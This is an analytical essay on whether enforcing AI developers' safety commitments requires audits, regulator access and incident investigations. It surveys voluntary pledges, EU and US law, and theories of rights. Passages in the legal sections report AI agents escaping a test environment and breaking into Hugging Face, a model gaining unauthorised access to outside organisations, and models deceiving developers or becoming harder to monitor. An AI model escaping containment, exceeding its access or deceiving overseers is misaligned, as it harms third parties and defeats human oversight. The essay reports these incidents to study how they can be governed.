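# Whether enforcing AI developers' safety commitments requires audit, access and incident-investigation rights

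## What AI developers have promised, and what it takes to enforce a promise

AI safety commitments are promises companies make about how they will build and release AI models, including which dangers they will test for, what safeguards they will add, and when they will hold a model back. Most come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2023 these companies have made such commitments to governments and in their own documents, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have turned some of them into law. Most of the evidence of whether a company keeps its commitments, such as test results, records of internal use and messages between staff, is held by the company itself. Proposals for enforcement therefore repeatedly include outside audits, access for regulators and researchers, and investigations after something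 has gone wrong.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks. According to the UK government, which announced the agreement together with South Korea, they also undertook to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. If one of them trained a model that gave more help with biological weapons than its threshold allows, found no safeguard that worked, and released the model anyway, an outsider would struggle to tell. The company would have chosen the threshold and run the tests, probably on a version without safeguards that customers never use. The outsider would have only the released product and whatever report the company published with it. Since the promise also covers development, a company could break it with a model that it never releases.

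### The commitments

Before the Seoul promise, several companies made eight promises to the Biden administration in July 2023. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, they agreed, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), guard the model weights (the trained parameters), reward people who report flaws, and publish a report with each major release. Outsiders can check whether a company runs a reward scheme or has published a report, but not how thoroughly the red team tested the models or which employees can reach the weights. Some of the promises are also loosely worded, such as those to "work toward" sharing information and "prioritize" research on societal risks. Promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market, and the companies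 meant all the promises to last until regulation on the same matters came into force.

At Seoul the companies added thresholds and a duty to publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks were due before a summit in France in early 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, although four more companies had by then joined the original sixteen. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai among the first signatories, but none of them is among METR's twelve. Unless METR overlooked something, these companies breached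 the commitment, and anyone could find this out by searching online.

It is harder to see whether a company follows its framework than whether it has published one. OpenAI's framework has two main levels. If a model reaches the "High" level in a category such as cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have them during development. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine set thresholds of this general type, nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had a clause about updating the framework. The wording varies a good deal. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, which leaves Amazon to decide what is appropriate. xAI says it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, and it is hard to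 see how a company could break such a promise.

The latest set is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduced most of the wording. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment;
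- an internal team that checks that these controls work;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

These promises are almost entirely about process. At Seoul, the companies said they would withhold a model that was too dangerous, but none of the accord's four layers specifies how dangerous a model would have to be for a company to withhold it.

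CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord has no legal force, and the signatories face no penalty for ignoring it and answer to no agency. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that they set no qualifications for the auditor and took on no duty to publish the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that an evaluator could therefore accept a narrow scope, or examine controls it had helped to design, and still issue a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter standards, but the gap she describes is plain from the accord's text. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force in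 December to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. By that second date they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance. The signatories conceded that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that proposals for mandatory evaluation and incident reporting were already circulating in Congress.

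### Legal standing, and who may rewrite the promise

The same commitment can be more or less binding depending on where it appears. The 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the accord are all voluntary, so they carry no penalty of their own. A statute can require a company to follow a framework the company wrote itself. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. A legislature can also set the content of a duty directly, as California did with the duty to publish. A company can rewrite its voluntary promises and usually its framework, but not the statutory duty to have one.

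GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the central pledge of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. In the third version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it gave a collective action problem as its reason. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It told Business Insider, in a statement that Firstpost quoted, that it would "no longer abide by its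 commitment to pause".

The new version added a report on the risks of Anthropic's models, published every three to six months, and public safety goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. One of those revisions made clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but a company can do that without promising anything.

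There is a serious argument for the change that bears directly on enforcement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". The quotation appears in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical survey by Gallagher, a member of the watchdog group the Midas Project. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic gave in to the pressure. But if he is right that it existed, a strict promise threatens the honesty of tests run by the company that made it. That could equally be a reason to make softer promises or to have someone else do the testing.

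Many outsiders think Anthropic broke its promise, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But an auditor checking the company against its current policy in March 2026 would have found no pledge to pause for it to breach. Auditors and inspectors can only hold a company to the text in force at the time. SB 53 does not close this gap, because Anthropic meets the statute's requirements through a separate compliance document. Gallagher, a critic, describes that document as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic confirms that it keeps the two documents separate.

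### From breach to sanction

Once a commitment's wording is settled, enforcing it takes four steps. Someone has to notice the breach (detection) and tie it to a particular company and model (attribution). Someone has to show that the conduct fell short of the commitment (proof of breach), and a body with authority has to impose a consequence (sanction). Enforcement can fail at any step, and different parties hold the evidence for different steps.

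Detecting a broken promise requires knowing what the company promised and what it did. The promise is usually public, but most of the conduct is not, and outsiders often learn of it only because the company tells them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The company judged the risk minimal and, in the same update, lengthened the interval to six months. No outsider could have found the missing methods by using the product. Sometimes, though, both the promise and the conduct are public. Although xAI's framework often used the word "may", it set one definite numerical limit by saying the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called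 MASK. Gallagher reports that a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on that test.

Even when the company's name is on a product, attribution often depends on which model the product contains. In February 2026 Google released an update to "Deep Think", a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised fresh evaluations after any material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that users had been running a new model all along. Google's deployment records would show whether they had. When someone has used a model to do damage,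 the equivalent evidence is the company's account records and conversation logs.

Proving a breach also requires someone to decide what the commitment means. OpenAI classed its model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity. Critics read its commitments as then requiring safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and another outside critic, Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. Hardly any facts were in dispute, so settling the matter required someone with the authority to interpret the wording, and an inspector with full access to OpenAI's offices would have added little.

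To decide on a sanction, a regulator may want evidence of intent and of earlier lapses, which is again in the company's files. The regulator also needs a penalty large enough to matter to the company. Gallagher puts the maximum under SB 53 at $1 million per violation and compares it with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

A regulator enforcing a duty of conduct has to prove only that the duty was breached, not that anyone was hurt, so it can act before any harm occurs. A victim who sues for damages must also prove harm and causation. Suppose an attacker shuts down a hospital's network with help from an AI model. The hospital can document the harm from its own records. To prove causation, it must show that the model's help made a difference and that the safeguard the company promised but left out would have prevented that help. The first point depends on logs of what the attacker asked and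 what the model answered. The second probably requires running the model again with the safeguard switched on. The company, not the hospital, holds the logs and the model.

### Audits, access rights and incident investigations

A substantive right is a right to an outcome or to certain conduct, such as the right not to be harmed by an AI system. A procedural right is a right to a process, such as an inspection, a hearing or an inquiry, that protects a substantive right. The dispute over enforcement concerns procedural rights to audit, access and incident investigation.

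| | Who acts | When | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | An outside party, often one that the developer hires | On a schedule or before a release, whether or not anything has gone wrong | To check claims or practices against a stated standard, using what a contract or statute lets the auditor see |
| Access right | A regulator or a researcher | Whenever the law allows, without waiting for an accident | To demand entry to models, records, premises or staff as a legal entitlement |
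| Incident investigation | A regulator, an independent body, or outsiders whom the developer invites | After a particular event | To establish what happened, why, and whether the company broke a duty; anything from voluntary cooperation to legal compulsion |

Audit, access and incident-investigation rights may or may not include the power to compel, meaning legal authority to obtain documents, data or testimony without the holder's consent. The accord's auditors will not have this power and will see only what the companies agree to show them. Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports works in much the same way. Anthropic picks the reviewers, although since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has had to approve the choice and can request a review itself. Audits and access rights mainly help detect and prove breaches. An investigation starts from a known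 event, so it mainly helps establish what caused the event and who was responsible.

### Three meanings of "requires"

Strictly read, the claim that enforcement requires these rights means that no enforcement is possible without them. One clear counterexample would disprove that claim, and the xAI case comes close, because people could compare two published numbers without entering the company's offices.

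In its weaker, practical sense, the claim is that some breaches come to light without these rights, through leaks, luck or a company's own admission, but too few to change how companies behave. A company that expects to gain from a breach has reason to hold back only if the gain is smaller than the expected penalty, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If, for illustration, one breach in twenty led to a fine of $1 million, the expected cost of each breach would be $50,000, a negligible sum for a frontier developer. Testing the claim in this sense requires knowing roughly what share of breaches outsiders catch now, and how far audits, access or investigations would raise it.

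By the same arithmetic, a fine of $20 million at the old rate of detection deters as much as a fine of $1 million that a company is certain to pay. Larger penalties, whistleblower protection and lawsuits might therefore partly substitute for inspections. In the cost sense, enforcement requires audit, access and incident-investigation rights if they are the cheapest way to get a given level of compliance. That depends on what the alternatives cost and on the price of audits, which Desai warns could shut out smaller developers.

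## What the law lets outsiders demand from AI developers

As of December 2026, European regulators can demand much more from AI developers than American ones can. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to require documents from developers of the most capable models, test those models itself, and fine companies that refuse. The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, and their attorneys general can sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company's public promises mislead its customers.

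| | EU AI Act (most capable models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FTC Act, section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Large frontier developers, on similar thresholds | Most businesses |
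| Is an audit required? | No, but a voluntary code calls for outside evaluation | No | No | No, but a settlement can impose one |
| Who may see records or test models | The Commission and experts it appoints, down to weights and source code | Emergency services office receives risk summaries; attorney general can subpoena records | A state oversight office receives reports; attorney general can subpoena records | FTC staff, for documents and testimony |
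| What the company must report after an incident | Serious incidents "without undue delay"; first report in 2 to 15 days under the code | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Nothing |
| Who may investigate | The AI Office, part of the Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general | FTC |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Usually none for a first deception; about $53,000 per violation of an order |

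### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Following the EU's code of practice is a recognised way to show compliance, though signing it is voluntary. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code includes a statement from its expert drafters, who assumed that these duties would reach only 5 to 15 companies.

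Article 55 of the Act requires companies to test very capable models, including by trying to make them misbehave, but they may do all of this testing in-house. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, overstated the requirement when she told journalists in November that the Act obliges companies to have outside experts test these models, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. The expectation of outside testing comes from the code, and even under the code a company may explain why it has no outside results to show, according to *AI Audits*, a legal memo from September 2025. The Act does require outside audits for some "high-risk" AI systems, a class defined by use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators have postponed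 the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

The postponement also affects incident reporting under Article 73, which will cover almost no systems until the classification rules apply. The article gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. Until they have told the authorities, providers may not alter the system in a way that could compromise a later inquiry into the causes. For frontier models, the code sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The drafters also recognised that relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices an incident, so signatories agree to keep records beforehand.

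The Commission's own powers come in stages. The AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue" with the company. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can then require any information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model directly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Officials may demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the company's employees have. They can also make the company switch off its logging so that it cannot monitor their tests. When appointing outside experts, the Commission must take into account any contract an expert has had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months.

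This still falls short of a general right of inspection. Each demand for access needs a legal basis, a purpose and reasons, and the AI Office cannot search a company's offices for evidence about a model. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a separate provision, Article 75a, allows interviews and inspections of premises, but only for certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model. ChatGPT would presumably qualify. Officials' power to enter a company's offices may therefore depend on whether they are investigating a model or a product built on it.

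If the AI Office finds a serious problem, the Commission can require the company to fix it, or can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *Article 93, EU AI Act* also lets the Commission make binding any commitments the company offers during the dialogue. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it provisionally finds that the company broke the Act.

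A company that ignores a request, answers misleadingly or refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to reduce a risk. That maximum is 3% of turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If one breach in twenty led to the maximum fine, the expected fine per breach would be €30 million, compared with $50,000 under California's cap of $1 million. European regulators could therefore deter breaches with a much lower detection rate than California's would need, provided they impose large fines.

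#### What the Commission has done since August

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq to the 29th. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. A second set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. They had to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, but Article 91 contains no such option for requests about models.

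In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

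On 6 November the Commission asked both companies more questions. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

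Virkkunen's explanation of why these questions were needed is the best evidence yet of how the reporting duty works in practice. She told ECO and other outlets that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If she is right, even an honest company will fail to report some incidents because it has not noticed them.

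Virkkunen said that information requests were the usual first step and that the Commission could still open investigations, although several outlets described the requests as an investigation. The Commission had announced no evaluation of a model under Article 92 by the end of November.

#### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, and the code covers the period before release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects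 the EU market, as at Hugging Face.

That reading would cover the break-in, but it may not cover the weak containment that made the break-in possible, since the company chose its containment while the exemption still applied. A court may have to decide, and the answer matters a good deal for the Seoul promise. If the exemption covers that choice, the AI Office would have no power to ask about a breach during development until something escaped.

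#### Who does the looking

The AI Office needs people and equipment to use these powers. In 2025 the drafters of the code urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 staff, and noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had recruited leading experts without any regulation to enforce. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German outlet Heise, reported that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing models. According to an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties currently depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

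These provisions give independent researchers no access right of their own. Experts on the Act's scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information and can issue an alert that leads to an evaluation. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints, and the AI Office runs a channel for whistleblowers.

The European Commission is also considering embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly as much access as an employee. Its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027. Topics include how much access evaluators should have, who should judge their qualifications, and on what grounds a company might redact or delay their reports. No European rule yet settles these points.

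### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer may change its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes the extent to which it used outside evaluators. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers.

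SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, if it injured nobody, would probably be reportable only as deception, and OpenAI would first have to make that judgement from its own logs.

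New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows much of the Californian model but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours after a company determines that an incident has occurred. It also creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience of supervising companies. Attorneys general in both states can subpoena records under their general powers, but they need some reason to start investigating.

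According to *AI Audits*, an earlier draft of SB 53 required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September 2025, and the RAISE Act's sponsors dropped a similar one. *AI Audits* argues that without audits, the default assurance is the developer's own documentation, and regulators will reconstruct events only after harm. The first claim is hard to dispute, but SB 53's regular risk summaries do give the state something to question before anyone is hurt.

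Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, provides for annual audits from 2028. An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, would have required an outside auditor to check each year whether a developer had followed its safety protocol, with access to all materials reasonably necessary. The developer would have had to publish the report within 90 days and let the attorney general see an unredacted copy. The auditor would also have had to identify any passages in the protocol that were too unclear to determine compliance. That requirement would address disputes like the one over OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

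Two other Californian bills concern those who would assess AI developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was to be voluntary, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. A register could make audits more trustworthy, but it would not affect a developer that never hires an auditor.

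### How the FTC can treat a broken promise

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. For decades it has applied this rule to companies that promise in their privacy policies not to share customers' data and then share it.

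The same reasoning could extend to a safety promise, but a company would have several defences. It could argue that the promise was too vague to break, which would be easy for xAI because its policy says it "may utilize" its thresholds. It could also argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of its maker's policy on biological weapons, though it would have to rebut the FTC's presumption that express claims matter to consumers. A company that announced a change of policy before acting on it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, would have an even stronger defence, because its customers could have read the new policy.

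The FTC's powers to gather evidence are much broader than its powers to punish. With a civil investigative demand, it can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath before filing a case. It needs only reason to believe that the company has relevant material, not proof of a breach. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it require reports from whole industries without suspecting any company of a breach. In September 2025 it used that section to question seven companies about companion chatbots. Neither power expressly gives FTC staff the right to test a model, whereas Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives European regulators that right.

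The FTC usually responds to a company's first deception by ordering it to stop, often with years of outside assessments. Large fines generally come only if the company breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 because the FTC found that it had violated a 2012 order. A frontier developer that broke a safety promise for the first time could therefore expect supervision and bad publicity, but probably not a fine large enough to offset its gains.

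Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). FTC investigations are normally confidential, so the public may not learn which promises are at issue unless the agency sues or settles. Virkkunen told ECO that several American states were also investigating.

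### Proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes tiered requirements for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. The very largest would also have to hire independent verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, for continuing assessments of their governance and safeguards. Unlike the White House accord, the Act would give verifiers a reason to be strict with the developers that pay them, because the government could withdraw their licences.

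The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is how far it should override state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Depending on how courts read "new", that could prevent other states from copying Illinois. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a different version, which would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. A week later, she had not released its text. The choice between the two versions would determine whether the act adds to what outsiders can demand or partly replaces it.

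The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, concerns emergencies. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, far more than any state can impose. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and whose operator earned at least $500 million from offering them to others in the previous year.

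The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it. As Broadband Breakfast points out, a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The EU's exemption for testing creates the same problem. Legislators have good reason to let companies provoke dangerous behaviour in a laboratory without filing a report each time. An exemption based on where the damage occurred, rather than where the test began, would keep that freedom and still cover cases where a model escapes the test.

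Both bills were in committee in late November. Lieu wants his passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any unpassed bill lapses. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Lieu will join the House leadership and is drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would leave states free to go further.

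Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that comes closest to combining audit, access and incident-investigation rights. MeriTalk reports that it calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, audits before release, and incident reports. Developers would have to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents. The framework is an outline rather than a bill, though Cantwell may chair the committee in the new Congress. Anthropic has also drafted legislation, the AEGIS Act, but a company's draft has no standing in Congress until a member introduces it. Another proposal, the ROOT CAUSE Act, concerns incident investigation.

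### Where each law relies on the company's own account

Existing laws are strongest at the end of the enforcement process and weakest at the beginning. The table shows what each law provides at each step.

| | Detection | Attribution | Proof of breach | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly the company's reports; the AI Office can also test models for systemic risk | Company records, which the Commission can demand | Compelled documents and direct tests; unsettled for conduct during testing | Large fines, restriction or recall |
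| California SB 53 | The company's publications and reports, plus whistleblowers | Company records, if the attorney general subpoenas them | The same records; no express right to test models | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The company's publications and reports | Company records, if the attorney general subpoenas them | The same records; no express right to test models | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
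| FTC Act | Press, complaints and industry-wide questions | Compelled documents and testimony | The same, plus evidence that the promise mattered to consumers | Usually an order first, with fines for breaking it |

Illinois's audits should add an annual check by someone other than the developer, starting in 2028 at the earliest. Until then, American regulators can compel a good deal of evidence once they suspect a breach, but they usually have to wait for the company, an employee or a journalist to give them grounds for suspicion. The AI Office is better placed because it can evaluate a model for systemic risk without first accusing the company of anything, though it has not yet announced that it has done so.

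## The case that a right is hollow without the means to prove a breach

When a developer breaks a safety commitment and someone is injured as a result, the victim may know even less than the regulators do, including whether an AI model had anything to do with it. Some philosophers and judges hold that a right is worth little in such circumstances, and a few hold that it does not exist. Applied to AI developers, their reasoning gives the following argument:

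1. If people have a right, someone else has a duty, and others can hold that person or company to it.
2. Nobody can hold a company to a duty without being able to establish that the company breached it.
3. When an AI developer breaches a safety duty, the developer itself holds most of the evidence.
4. A developer will not reliably hand over evidence against itself unless the law makes it do so.
5. So a right not to be harmed by AI systems requires audits, access for regulators and researchers, and incident investigations.

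Premises 1 and 2 are about the nature of rights, and premises 3 and 4 are about how companies behave. The argument is weakest at its conclusion, which includes three procedures that appear in none of the premises.

### Does a right exist before anyone can enforce it?

William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* set out English law in the 1760s, wrote that "where there is a legal right, there is also a legal remedy". The best-known case for this maxim is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), which Open Casebook reproduces and in which Chief Justice John Marshall quoted Blackstone. President Adams had appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace, but the next secretary of state, James Madison, refused to hand over the signed commission. Marshall held that Marbury had a right to the commission and that the law gave him a remedy. But Marbury had come to the wrong court,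 as Teaching American History's *Marbury v. Madison* explains, and he never got his commission.

Marbury also had trouble getting evidence, because some of the people who could confirm that his commission existed were officials of the department withholding it. Two clerks objected to testifying, and the court had to order them to answer.

American courts have never applied the maxim consistently. Marshall also wrote that every right must have a remedy, but *Constitutional Remedies*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, qualifies this with "Not quite". If a police officer violates someone's constitutional rights, for instance, the victim may recover nothing because the officer has immunity, yet lawyers still say the victim had a right. The maxim is therefore better read as an ideal that the law often fails to meet than as a definition of a right.

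The philosopher Onora O'Neill makes a stronger claim about rights to goods and services, such as food or medical care. She writes that these rights "must be institutionalized: if they are not there is no right". Her reason is that declaring such a right leaves open who must provide the food or care, so a hungry person has nobody to claim from until an institution assigns that duty.

Everyone, including every AI developer, already has a duty not to harm others, so O'Neill's argument does not show that the right not to be harmed needs an institution in order to exist. The argument applies better to a right to have dangerous models tested before release, since somebody has to carry out the tests and pay for them. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments took on that job by name, but they did not give anyone outside a claim against them.

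The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen quotes O'Neill's words in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (2004), but disagrees with her. He argues that human rights are ethical demands, which people can have before any law recognises them. Jeremy Bentham had called a right "the child of law". Sen, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, holds that rights can also lead to laws, since people often pass laws because they already believe in a right. If a right could not exist before its institutions, nobody could complain that the institutions were missing.

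Sen says a right can create two kinds of duty. The right not to be tortured gives a would-be torturer a precise duty not to torture, and everyone else a looser duty to consider what they can reasonably do to prevent torture, which may include campaigning for an institution that does not yet exist. He adds that law is sometimes the wrong way to secure a right. A wife may have a moral right to a say in family decisions, but few people would want the police to arrest a husband who failed to consult her.

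Sen seems right that rights can exist without enforcement. Someone murdered with an untraceable poison has still been wronged. In the same way, a right not to be harmed by AI means something even without procedures to establish harm. But the right alone does much less for the victim, and Sen doesn't claim otherwise. Where no law applies, he relies on public pressure and on groups that monitor and publicise abuses. His example is Pakistan's Human Rights Commission, which was remarkably effective at identifying violations despite having no special legal status. Such monitors can interview former prisoners and visit villages. Outsiders investigating whether a developer skipped a test have far fewer witnesses, most of whom work for the company.

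### What a right is worth

In a more modest version of the argument, the right exists, and the question is what it is worth to the person who has it. The American philosopher Henry Shue built this question into his definition of a right in *Basic Rights* (1980). Cohen's *Must Rights Impose Enforceable Positive Duties?* (2004), which examines the definition critically, quotes its three parts. A right gives a person the basis for a justified demand, the demand is for the actual enjoyment of something, and that enjoyment must be "socially guaranteed against standard threats". On this definition, a person who has avoided attack only by luck does not yet enjoy a right to security. Other people must have arranged to protect her from the usual dangers, though not from every danger imaginable.

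So even rights that seem to require only restraint cost money to protect. A blog post on Shue's work lists security, legal and judicial services among the things they need (Oxford University Press, 2018). Shue also warned that a proclamation is often "the substitute of the promise in the place of the fulfillment" (quoted in Oxford University Press, 2018). The White House accord, which carries no penalty, could be such a proclamation.

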